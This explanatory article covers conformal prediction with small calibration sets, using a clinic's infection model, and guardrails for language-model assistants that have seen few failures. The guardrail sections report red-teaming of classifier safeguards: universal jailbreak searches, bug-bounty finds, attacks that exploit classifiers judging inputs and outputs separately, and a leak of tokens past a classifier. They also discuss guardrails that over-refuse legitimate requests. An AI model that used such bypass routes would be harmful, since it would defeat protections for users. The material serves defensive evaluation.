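The guarantee depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration patients and the new patient is equally likely. The new patient's score then has the same chance of taking any of the $n + 1$ possible ranks. If no two scores are equal, the chance that it is among the $k$ lowest is

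$$P(\text{set contains the true outcome}) = \frac{k}{n+1},$$

which is at least $1 - \alpha$ and exceeds it by less than $1/(n+1)$. For the clinic it is 91/101, or 90.1%.

This calculation doesn't include the model's quality. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would reach the target, but the sets would be useless. The guarantee can also be uninformative when there are too few calibration examples. With eight examples and a 90% target, $k$ is 9, but there is no ninth score. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so every set contains every possible outcome.

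### Coverage with one fixed calibration set

The 90.1% is an average over both the patients who might arrive and the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this average doesn't fit the way hospitals work. A hospital calibrates once, or seldom, and applies the same threshold to every later patient, whereas the average would describe a hospital that collected a fresh calibration set before each round of use. If the model happened to do unusually well on the calibration patients, the threshold will be too low for as long as the hospital uses it.

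For one fixed calibration set, the coverage is a fixed number that nobody knows. But its distribution over possible calibration sets has an exact form, provided that the scores are continuous and the patients are independent draws from one population. Let $F(s)$ be the chance that a new patient's score is at most $s$. A threshold of $s$ then gives a coverage of $F(s)$. Applying $F$ to the calibration scores turns them into $n$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The coverage $C$ is the $k$-th lowest of these numbers, so it follows a beta distribution:

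$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\, n + 1 - k).$$

The mean of this distribution is $k/(n+1)$. The usual guarantee therefore concerns only the mean, as Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) note in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*.

With a 90% target and $n = 10$, the rank $k$ is 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten random numbers are below 0.85, which has a probability of $0.85^{10} = 0.197$, or about 20%. With $n = 50$, the rank is 46, and coverage is below 85% if at least 46 of the 50 numbers are:

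$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{50}{i}\, 0.15^i\, 0.85^{50-i} = 0.112.$$

The table gives the same calculation for other sizes. When coverage is below 80%, the sets miss the true outcome more than twice as often as the developers intended.

| Calibration examples | Rank $k$ | Mean coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% | 10.7% |
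| 30 | 28 | 90.3% | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples as a rough guideline, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

Kladny and colleagues checked the effect with a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. They trained the model on 10,000 images, divided part of the rest into many small calibration sets, and measured the coverage each set gave on the remaining images. With ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%, almost exactly what the beta distribution predicts. With 200 images per set, none fell below 85%. The distribution still gives a 1.5% chance of such a shortfall at that size, so a few would probably turn up among several hundred calibration sets.

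The close match is expected, because the researchers drew the calibration and evaluation images from the same pool, as the theory assumes. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic under favourable conditions, but a model used at a new hospital could do worse.

### Ten infected patients

With 100 calibration patients, the clinic has only a 5.5% chance of coverage below 85%. But this coverage is an average over all patients, nine in ten of whom are uninfected. The prediction sets could reach 90% coverage by containing the true label for every uninfected patient and for no infected ones.

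Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, found a similar pattern in models that predict the properties of possible drugs. With a 90% target, overall coverage on one dataset was 90.2%, but it was 98.1% for the common class and 64.8% for the rare one. On a dataset where 8% of the compounds were toxic, the sets covered only 4.2% of the toxic ones. The study is a preprint by two authors at a preparatory school, and the second result comes from test sets with about 28 toxic compounds each. Still, the effect follows from simple arithmetic. If overall coverage is exactly on target, then

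$$\text{shortfall of the rare class} = \text{surplus of the common class} \times \frac{\text{share of the common class}}{\text{share of the rare class}}.$$

At the clinic, the last factor is 9. Suppose overall coverage meets the 90% target and the sets cover 98% of uninfected patients, 8 points above it. Coverage of infected patients is then $8 \times 9 = 72$ points below the target, at 18%.

The standard remedy is class-conditional calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each outcome. The software includes "infected" in the prediction set if its score is within the threshold from the infected calibration patients, and "uninfected" if its score is within the threshold from the uninfected ones. In the study of drug compounds, this brought coverage of the rare class back to about 90% or more on every dataset, but it also made the sets larger. For the dataset with 8% toxic compounds,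 the average set grew from 0.99 to 1.75 of the two possible outcomes, so most sets no longer distinguished toxic from harmless.

For infected patients, the clinic's guarantee now depends on only $n = 10$ calibration examples. The threshold is the highest score among the ten, which belongs to the infected patient with the lowest estimated risk. If the model gave that patient a risk of 6%, the prediction set includes "infected" for every new patient with an estimated risk of at least 6%. If that patient had been in the test set instead, the lowest estimated risk among the infected calibration patients might have been 25%, and the clinic would send home many more people based on the model's predictions.

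The clinic sees about 260 infected patients a year. At the average coverage of 90.9%, about 24 of them would get a prediction set without "infected". But there is about a one in nine chance that the clinic's coverage is below 80%, in which case more than 52 would. The clinic's test set would be little help in detecting this, because it also has only ten infected patients. If the true coverage were 80%, there would still be a 38% chance that the prediction sets covered at least nine of those ten.

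*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports that in iNaturalist-2018, a large collection of wildlife photographs, the median class has only two images left for calibration. With a 90% target and a separate threshold for each class, any class with fewer than nine calibration examples would be in every prediction set. The paper's method uses the model's own parameters to calculate a threshold for classes without calibration examples. On ImageNet, this raised the coverage of the worst-covered class by about 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.6 to 11). But the method guarantees coverage only on average over all classes.

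### Choosing a higher rank

The clinic could instead choose a threshold that makes low coverage unlikely. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose this for models that stand in for slow engineering simulations. They point out that even a large dataset can contain few calibration examples for one region of an aircraft. In their approach, the developers choose a minimum coverage $c$ and an accepted chance $\delta$ of falling below it. They then use the lowest rank $m$ for which

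$$P\big(\text{Beta}(m,\, n + 1 - m) < c\big) \leq \delta.$$

(The paper's own equation for the rank has $1 - \delta$ in place of $\delta$, which contradicts its definition of the guarantee.)

With all 100 calibration patients, $c = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the rank rises from 91 to 96. The clinic can then be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%, and the mean coverage is 95%. If the 96th lowest score is 0.85, the software includes every outcome with a probability of at least 15%, instead of at least 30%. The set for the patient with the 20% risk, which used to contain only "uninfected", now contains both outcomes, so the patient goes to the nurse.

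With ten infected patients, no rank is high enough, because even the highest score gives only $1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$ confidence that coverage is at least 90%. For 95% confidence, the clinic needs 29 infected patients, because $0.9^{29}$ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05. It sees five a week, so it could collect the other 19 in about four weeks and would have their outcomes a month later. Until then, it could relax its requirements, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest for sets that are too large. With ten patients, it can have 95% confidence that coverage is at least 74%, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05.

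Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues tested their method on simulated errors, drawing 10,000 calibration sets of each size. With 100 examples, the standard method's coverage was below 90% in nearly half of the sets and below 86% in about a tenth. The new rank removed most of these shortfalls. Because the simulation met all the assumptions by design, it tests the formula and the code but gives no evidence about how the method performs on real data.

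### Using unlabelled patients

At any time, about 214 of the clinic's patients are still waiting for a confirmed outcome. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score*, use such cases to enlarge the calibration set. But a conformal score requires the true outcome, and assuming that the model's most likely answer is right would make both the scores and the threshold too low.

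Their method corrects for this by using errors measured on labelled cases. Suppose a new patient has an estimated infection risk of 12%. The software assumes the more likely outcome, "uninfected", which gives a provisional score of 0.12. It then finds the labelled patient with the most similar provisional score, say 0.11, and adds the difference between that patient's real and provisional scores to the new patient's score. If the labelled patient was uninfected, the real score was also 0.11, so the new patient's score stays at 0.12. If the labelled patient was infected, the real score was 0.89, so the new patient's score rises by 0.78 to 0.90. The threshold is calculated from all the scores, real and estimated.

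Zhou and colleagues measured the average distance between coverage and its target, whether above or below. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this gap was 6.4 percentage points with ten labelled images. Adding 4,000 unlabelled images reduced it to 1.1 points, and the average prediction set shrank from 1.6 to 1.27 classes. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With 50 labelled images, adding 20,000 unlabelled ones reduced the gap from 3.3 to 2.1 points.

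This method can bias coverage, because the estimated scores may be systematically too high or too low. Adding unlabelled cases doesn't correct the bias, since their scores are all estimated from the same few labelled cases. The method also requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to be independent draws from the same population, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

The unlabelled patients may be of little use for the clinic's main concern, because nobody knows which of them are infected. If the clinic used the model to pick out the infected ones, it would leave out those the model misses, whose high scores should raise the threshold.

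### Distribution shift

Both remedies assume that new patients resemble the calibration patients. If the population changes, even a very large calibration set can give the wrong threshold.

For covariate shift, developers can correct the threshold by giving more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new population. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this method, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each calibration patient gets a weight equal to the ratio

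$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the new population}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the old population}}.$$

Suppose the clinic takes on a care home and the share of patients over 80 rises from 10% to 40%. The ten calibration patients over 80 each get a weight of 4, and the other 90 each get a weight of 2/3. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted set holds as much information as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2 = 100^2 / 200 = 50$ equally weighted patients, so the correction halves the effective size of an already small set. The guarantee also requires the true ratios, which the clinic would have to estimate.

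Label shift has less effect on class-conditional calibration than on overall calibration. If an outbreak doubles the share of infected patients, class-conditional sets still cover the same proportion of infected patients. In the earlier example, sets calibrated only for overall coverage covered 98% of uninfected patients and 18% of infected ones. If the infected share doubled from 10% to 20%, their overall coverage would fall from 90% to 82%.

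Concept shift is harder to correct. If the strain that causes little fever arrived, many infected patients' prediction sets would no longer include "infected". Average coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new populations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If at most one patient in ten comes from a changed population, coverage falls by at most ten percentage points. But the clinic can't calculate this limit without knowing how much has changed. The limit is also much weaker for infected patients alone. If half of them had the new strain, their coverage could fall by up to 50 percentage points.

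Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a real example of distribution shift, with eight tasks from a company's supply chain, such as predicting an order's payment terms. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July 2020 and tested them on later ones. The target coverage was 90%, and coverage on held-out records from the calibration period ranged from 84% to nearly 100%. On the later records, it fell by more than 70 percentage points for three tasks, by 8 to 19 points for four, and by 0.1 points for one. In the worst cases, the models also became more confident.

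Standard tests for shift flagged all eight tasks, so they could not distinguish the harmless cases from the disastrous ones. Lee found that coverage tended to fall further when a model relied heavily on a single input. Developers can measure this reliance before deployment, which would make it a useful warning sign, but the relationship was weak for random forests and neural networks, and two of the five tasks that Lee's cutoff marked as risky had been judged robust. A method that adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive restored overall coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative. At the clinic, these adjustments would lag by at least 30 days.

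*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) avoids the wait for labels by calibrating on unlabelled cases from the new setting, using the model's own answers as provisional labels. In tests on standard image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but again made the prediction sets larger. The method relies on the model being mostly right in the new setting, which the clinic could not assume after a concept shift.

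### The case for the method

Kladny and colleagues accept the mathematics of conformal prediction and consider the method valuable when the calibration set is large enough. But they warn that people may take the guarantee to mean that its size doesn't matter.

Even with few examples, conformal prediction has an advantage over the model's own probabilities, which carry no guarantee. It makes no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). If exchangeability holds, a poor model produces larger sets, which staff can see, while average coverage stays on target. The clinic can also use the beta distribution to work out how uncertain its coverage is before it collects any calibration data. It could then tell its nurses, with 95% confidence, that the sets include "infected" for at least 74% of infected patients, which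 is much harder to misunderstand than "90% guaranteed".

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) gives a Bayesian version of conformal prediction that describes the range of losses likely in use, rather than only their average, and includes split conformal prediction as a special case. It shows the uncertainty more fully, but it doesn't make up for having only ten infected patients in the calibration data.

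Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration set, so the clinic could use all 500 training and calibration patients, 50 of them infected, for both purposes. For each new patient, the software adds the patient to the data once as infected and once as uninfected, refits the model each time, and compares the patient's score with everyone else's. Refitting twice per patient is fast for logistic regression but can be far too slow for a large network. The average guarantee stays the same, but the beta distribution no longer applies to one fixed dataset. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) states that a guarantee for one dataset also requires the model to be stable, which roughly means that it changes little when one patient is added or removed. A model fitted to 50 infected patients may not meet this requirement.

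## Guardrails for language models and agents when few failures are known

Scarce data can be a problem for guardrails around large language models as well as for small models like the clinic's infection model, which learned from 400 patients. A large language model learns from a vast amount of text, but its guardrail has to separate acceptable from unacceptable answers in one particular deployment, and there may be very few examples of unacceptable ones.

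Suppose the clinic adds a language-model assistant that answers patients' messages and can look up their records. The clinic's policy forbids it from giving test results to relatives without the patient's consent. In the first month, staff find seven answers that broke this rule or a similar one. The model was trained on a great deal of text about medical privacy, but none about how this clinic handles consent. Known failures are also scarce when a kind of harm is newly discovered, because nobody has had time to collect cases, and in little-used languages in which few patients have written to the assistant.

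A rule can make the assistant check for a consent form before it opens a record, but it can't easily recognise an answer that merely hints at a result. The clinic would need a learned guardrail for that, and it has only seven failures to train it on. It could generate more examples from its written policy, generalise from the seven, or start with a ready-made guardrail and adapt it as users report mistakes.

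### Training examples from a written policy

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, generates the examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a guardrail trained from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In their example on chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The developers then proceed as follows:

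1. A language model that has no training in refusing requests writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. A second model removes any text in which the first one refused after all.
3. Software varies the examples, for instance by paraphrasing them or translating them into other languages.
4. The developers add harmless questions and answers from other sources, so that the guardrail also learns what ordinary use looks like.
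5. They train two classifiers on all this, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs.

The output classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. In training, every opening part of an answer therefore gets the label of the whole. Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let $p_t$ be the classifier's estimate of the risk after $t$ tokens (words or parts of words). The main part of the training penalty for an answer of $T$ tokens is

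$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y \ln p_t + (1-y)\ln(1-p_t) \,\big].$$

The classifier thus learns to recognise early signs that an answer will become harmful. In use, the software stops the answer as soon as $p_t$ exceeds a threshold.

The permitted categories keep the classifier from blocking too much. If the clinic's constitution only forbade giving test results to relatives, the classifier might learn to block every message that mentions results and a relative, including one from a mother asking about her six-year-old's test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guardrail, lists legitimate contexts for each harm, such as journalism and victim support. The guardrail's developers generate harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. They also divide broad areas of risk into narrow ones so that rare risks get their own examples.

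Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by classifiers. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a domain. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, but it also refused many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but needed 23.7% more compute.

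The 3,000-hour and 0.38-point figures therefore describe different systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, says that the version that used less compute was similarly robust "on synthetic evaluations".

Testers later found weaknesses that these evaluations had missed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a first-generation system. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. One problem was that the system's two classifiers judged inputs and outputs separately, and some answers look harmless without the question. The successor judges the whole exchange, and testers found 2 such vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it.

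That is about half the rate, but there were very few finds. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 25% chance that at most 2 of the 15 finds came from the attempts on the newer one. The final version had one find in 198,000 attempts, and the same calculation gives about 15%. An improvement is plausible because the new design addresses a known weakness, but these counts alone don't establish it.

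Judging whole exchanges increased the safeguards' compute by about 50%, so Cunningham and colleagues put a first classifier in front of the main one. It uses about a third as much compute and passes on about 10% of the traffic. The pair therefore uses $\frac{1}{3} + 0.1 \approx 43\%$ of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads internal values the language model already computes. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system increases compute by about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. At that rate, the clinic would see one wrong refusal every two weeks if it received 1,000 harmless messages a week.

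Generated examples can make up for missing failures, but, as with rules, somebody still has to know which failures to describe.

### Generalising from a handful of failures

The clinic could store its seven failures and show the guardrail the most similar ones whenever a new message arrives. It could also have a language model write general rules from those failures. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that uses general rules more cautiously. The paper compares it with Synapse, which stores individual cases, ReasoningBank, which stores general rules, and AGrail, which keeps a checklist.

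They measured performance by macro-F1. For one of the two possible decisions, allow or refuse, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the cases in which the guardrail rightly made that decision, $FP$ those in which it wrongly made it, and $FN$ those in which it should have made it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average for the two decisions, and 1 is perfect. The researchers also repeated the test with some of the reported failures mislabelled, since users can be wrong about what counts as a mistake.

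| Method | All reports correct | 10% mislabelled | 20% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail (checklist) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse (stored cases) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank (general rules) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules did better than stored cases when all the reports were correct, but lost this advantage when a fifth of them were wrong. A mislabelled case misleads the guardrail only about similar messages, whereas a rule based on it can affect many others. The comparison applies only to Kim and colleagues' versions of Synapse and ReasoningBank, which were originally designed for longer agent tasks with more feedback.

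A rule can also be too broad even when every report is correct. "Never give results to relatives" fits all the clinic's failures, but it would block the six-year-old's mother from getting her child's results.

### Adapting a fixed guardrail from user reports

LiSA never retrains the guardrail. It keeps a collection of written policies and adds the relevant ones to the guardrail's instructions:

1. During the day, the guardrail allows or refuses each request, and users report mistakes.
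2. At the end of the day, a larger language model turns the new reports into at most three broad policies. Each recommends allowing or refusing a kind of request, such as "refuse to give results to relatives".
3. Software groups policies with similar meanings, keeps the most typical one in each group and adds up the evidence for the group.
4. The software also looks for groups of similar cases in which some requests should be allowed and others refused. For these it writes local rules based on the details that differ, such as whether the patient is a small child.
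5. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves up to two broad policies and two local rules. It drops any broad policy with too little evidence and gives the rest to the guardrail. If nothing is left, the guardrail decides as it did before.

To measure the evidence for a broad policy, LiSA counts the reports that support it ($s$) and those that contradict it ($c$). It starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, so the counts lead to a $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)$ distribution for the policy's accuracy. LiSA uses the policy only if the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that the accuracy exceeds with a probability of 95%, is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the quantile is

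$$0.05^{1/(s+1)}.$$

This value is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so a policy needs five supporting reports to be accepted, or seven if one report contradicts it. A test based on the simple share of supporting reports would accept a policy after one report, because one out of one is 100%.

When 20% of the reports were mislabelled, LiSA scored 0.917 with the quantile test, 0.883 with the simple share and 0.854 with no test of the evidence. With correct reports, removing the test hardly changed the average (0.959 instead of 0.962), while removing the local rules lowered it to 0.931. Evidently, the local rules deal with policies that are too broad, and the test keeps out policies based on bad reports.

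If the clinic received two reports a month about relatives, a rule about relatives would come into use in the third month, when it would have the five supporting reports it needs.

A busier service could reach five much sooner, but some of those reports might be irrelevant to the policy. When LiSA writes policies from a day's reports, it counts every report that day with the same correct decision as support, whatever the report is about. If users report five unrelated requests that the guardrail should have refused, a "refuse" policy based on just one of them can come into use immediately. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. Kim and colleagues prove that the expected error rate of a policy in use is at most $(1 - 0.55) + 0.05 = 50\%$. They describe 0.55 as a starting point that each operator should adjust.

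The larger uncertainty is whether real users would report enough mistakes. The tests simulated five or ten days with 50 or 60 requests a day, and LiSA received a report of every mistake by the end of the day. A guardrail that classified 80% of 50 requests correctly would receive ten reports on its first day, more than the clinic got in a month.

Real reports may also be one-sided. A patient whom the assistant wrongly refuses is likely to complain, but a daughter who receives her mother's results may see no reason to report it. LiSA would then learn mostly from wrong refusals and become more permissive, even though every report was correct. The mislabelling tests don't cover this bias because they changed labels at random. The clinic could require more evidence for "allow" policies than for "refuse" policies. LiSA has a setting for this, but Kim and colleagues say their tests do not show how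 well it controls the balance between allowing and refusing.

### New interfaces and little-used languages

A guardrail can also fail on a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar form. For example, the assistant might reveal a test result in a reply to a patient or in a request to an email program. If the guardrail was trained on conversations, its training data may not include any such requests.

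*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on logs of agents' actions (ATBench) and on two benchmarks where the guardrail must apply a policy supplied with each case (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). The table gives F1 for unsafe cases.

| Guardrail | Main training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 10% | 4% | 57% |
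| AgentDoG-4B | Agent logs | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7% | 88% | 72% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | The same cases in several forms | 66% | 65% | 75% |

Qwen3Guard scored 85% on ordinary prompts from one standard test but only 10% on agent logs, which means that it missed at least 90% of the unsafe cases or that at least 90% of its alarms were false. The specialised guardrails did well on the form of input they were trained for, but PolicyGuard was almost useless on agent logs. UniGuard was more consistent but scored only around 65%. A guardrail that flagged everything would score 67% on a test where half the cases are unsafe.

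To build UniGuard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard on all the versions. One part of the training brings the model's internal representations of the same case closer together. Another part corrects its confidence. If the model gives its answer on one version a confidence of $c$, and gives the right answer an average probability of $r$ on the other versions, the penalty is

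$$\lambda_{\text{over}} \max(0,\, c - r - \delta_+)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}} \max(0,\, r - c - \delta_-)^2.$$

The constants $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ allow small differences. The developers make $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ larger than $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ because an overconfident mistake goes through unchecked, while an underconfident answer only causes an extra review.

Most of the improvement came from the rewritten cases. Ordinary training on them raised the average F1 on the three benchmarks from 24% to 56%, and the two additional parts raised it to 69%. The confidence penalty had little effect on F1, but it cut the gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy from 25 to 38 percentage points down to 6 to 10. A small gap matters if the clinic wants a person to review the guardrail's doubtful decisions. Every public guardrail in the comparison had a gap of more than 30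 points on at least one benchmark.

The clinic could rewrite each of its seven failures in five forms to get 35 training examples, but these would still describe only seven failures. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new kinds of harm, and they warn that synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones.

A little-used language poses a similar problem. Translation can supply any number of examples, and Sharma and colleagues use it to vary their training data. But a message translated from English may differ from what a native speaker would write. For example, patients may refer to relatives or describe symptoms in ways that no translation contains. If the clinic also translated its test messages, it would not see these differences in the test results.

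The clinic would therefore need test messages from native speakers of each language. If the guardrail caught all 30 of 30 test messages that should be blocked, the clinic could say with 95% confidence only that the guardrail misses fewer than about 10% of such messages. Results in English can't replace these tests, and Kim and colleagues tested LiSA only in English, leaving other languages to future work. PolyGuard, a moderation tool they cite, covers 17 languages, a small fraction of the world's total.

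### Missed cases and tests with the same blind spots

A guardrail's log looks the same whether the answer it let through was harmful or harmless. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 1,000 answers a week, about five of which break the policy, and the guardrail blocks four of those. If a new kind of failure appears and the guardrail starts to block only two, the log shows only the drop from four blocks to two. But the number of bad answers varies from week to week, and a guardrail that worked as well as before would also block two or fewer in about 24% of weeks. Fewer blocks could also mean that the assistant had improved.

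A two-stage guardrail can hide misses in another way, because the second stage never sees the exchanges that the first stage clears. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$. Checking only the exchanges that reached the second stage would give a catch rate of 90%.

The software around the guardrail can fail too. During Anthropic's first bug bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

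Synthetic tests have a further weakness when they come from the same source as the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses the categories of its constitution to generate the training data and to audit and evaluate the guardrail. If a constitution omits a kind of harm, the training examples and any tests built from the same categories will omit it too. The guardrail can then get an excellent score without being tested on that harm. The clinic could reduce the overlap by asking people who had not seen the constitution to write the test messages.

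Human testing can also miss failures. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in their bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system they tested before the final one. Experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even an estimate of how many types of failure remain unseen depends on who has searched and how.

### Silent failures of agents

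An agent carries out a task in several steps, so it can fail even when a guardrail would block none of its answers. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure that may not show up in the usual measurements. In one, the system's outputs become repetitive while its accuracy stays the same. Bajaj cites this case as "empirical data", with accuracy steady at 0.86 to 0.88 while output diversity fell 6.5-fold.

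The figures come from a simulation. Pandey generated 100 outputs for each of five weeks, reduced the number of categories they came from, and held accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88.

| Week | Categories | Accuracy | Diversity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.867 |

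Diversity is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so its fall from 20/100 to 3/100 (6.7-fold, slightly more than Pandey states) follows directly from the set-up. The steady accuracy also follows from the set-up. The simulation illustrates how such a failure could look, but it can't show that accuracy stays steady in real systems when outputs narrow. Pandey describes a real recommendation system that became repetitive without anyone noticing for one to two weeks, but gives no data from it. Bajaj discloses that Pandey was also the second annotator for Bajaj's collection of incidents.

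The table also reveals a problem with entropy, which Pandey recommends as an early warning. It measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of outputs in category $k$. Pandey's figures use the number of categories in that week for $K$, so eight evenly used categories score as high as twenty. Entropy was higher in week 4 than in week 1, although 12 of the 20 categories had disappeared. With $K$ fixed at 20, it would have fallen to about 0.68 in week 4 and 0.32 in week 5. The clinic could use this version to notice if its assistant began to give nearly everyone the same three pieces of advice. However, the alarm would also go off during a flu outbreak, when many patients really do need the same advice.

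Another of Pandey's failures starts with a tool. Suppose the assistant looks up a patient's record, but the database is slow and the software returns an old copy instead of an error. The copy has the right format, so the assistant answers as usual, and its answer may not take yesterday's blood test into account. In Pandey's simulation of such a fault, the share of incomplete tool responses rose from 4% to 58% while accuracy fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. These figures are also invented, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. The clinic's software can label each response as complete, partial or failed, and a rule can stop the assistant from answering based on a partial one.

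An early mistake can also make every later step wrong. If the assistant opens the record of another patient with the same name, it may read the results correctly, apply the right guideline and write a clear answer, all for the wrong person. Pandey simulated a five-step process in which the first step had a confidence of 0.31 and the others averaged 0.875. The average for all five was 0.76, which looks acceptable, so Pandey's method checks each step separately and flags the first.

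This works only if the first step has low confidence. In the real incident that Pandey describes, the system chose a near-duplicate of the right client with high confidence, and nobody noticed for several days. Checking each step's confidence would have missed the error. The clinic would do better to have the software compare a second detail, such as the date of birth, before the assistant opens a record.

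## Testing before deployment with few examples

Guardrails limit the harm from a model's errors, but before relying on the model, the clinic still needs to know how many errors to expect. The model's developers set aside 100 patients, ten of them infected, to test this.

### What a small test can show

Suppose the model catches nine of the ten. Its sensitivity, the share of infected patients it catches, is then 90% in the test. The exact 95% interval for the true sensitivity leaves out only values that would make this result very unlikely. At the lower end $p$, a model would catch nine or more of ten patients only 2.5% of the time:

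$$10p^9(1-p) + p^{10} = 0.025, \quad \text{so } p = 0.555.$$

At the upper end, a model would catch nine or fewer infections only 2.5% of the time, so $1 - p^{10} = 0.025$ and $p = 0.997$. The model might miss anywhere from almost none of the infections to nearly half of them.

A test without any failures also leaves a lot open. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is $(1-f)^n$. This chance stays above 5% as long as

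$$f < 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

an approximation known as the rule of three. If the clinic's assistant answers 100 test messages without a mistake, its failure rate could still be 3%, which means 30 bad answers a week if it writes 1,000. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Requiring a perfect score can also reject good models. To show with 95% confidence that the model catches more than 80% of infections, the clinic needs at least 14 infected patients and no misses. A model that catches 90% of infections would pass this test only 23% of the time ($0.9^{14}$). With 82 infected patients, the clinic could allow up to ten misses, and the same model would pass 81% of the time. But at five infected patients a week, collecting that many would take more than 16 weeks.

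### Normal approximations and priors

Many evaluations use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. For a measured share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ cases, it is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

The formula works well for thousands of cases but not for ten.

| 95% interval for the sensitivity | Nine of ten caught | Ten of ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 71% to 109% | 100% to 100% |
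| Exact | 56% to 99.7% | 69% to 100% |
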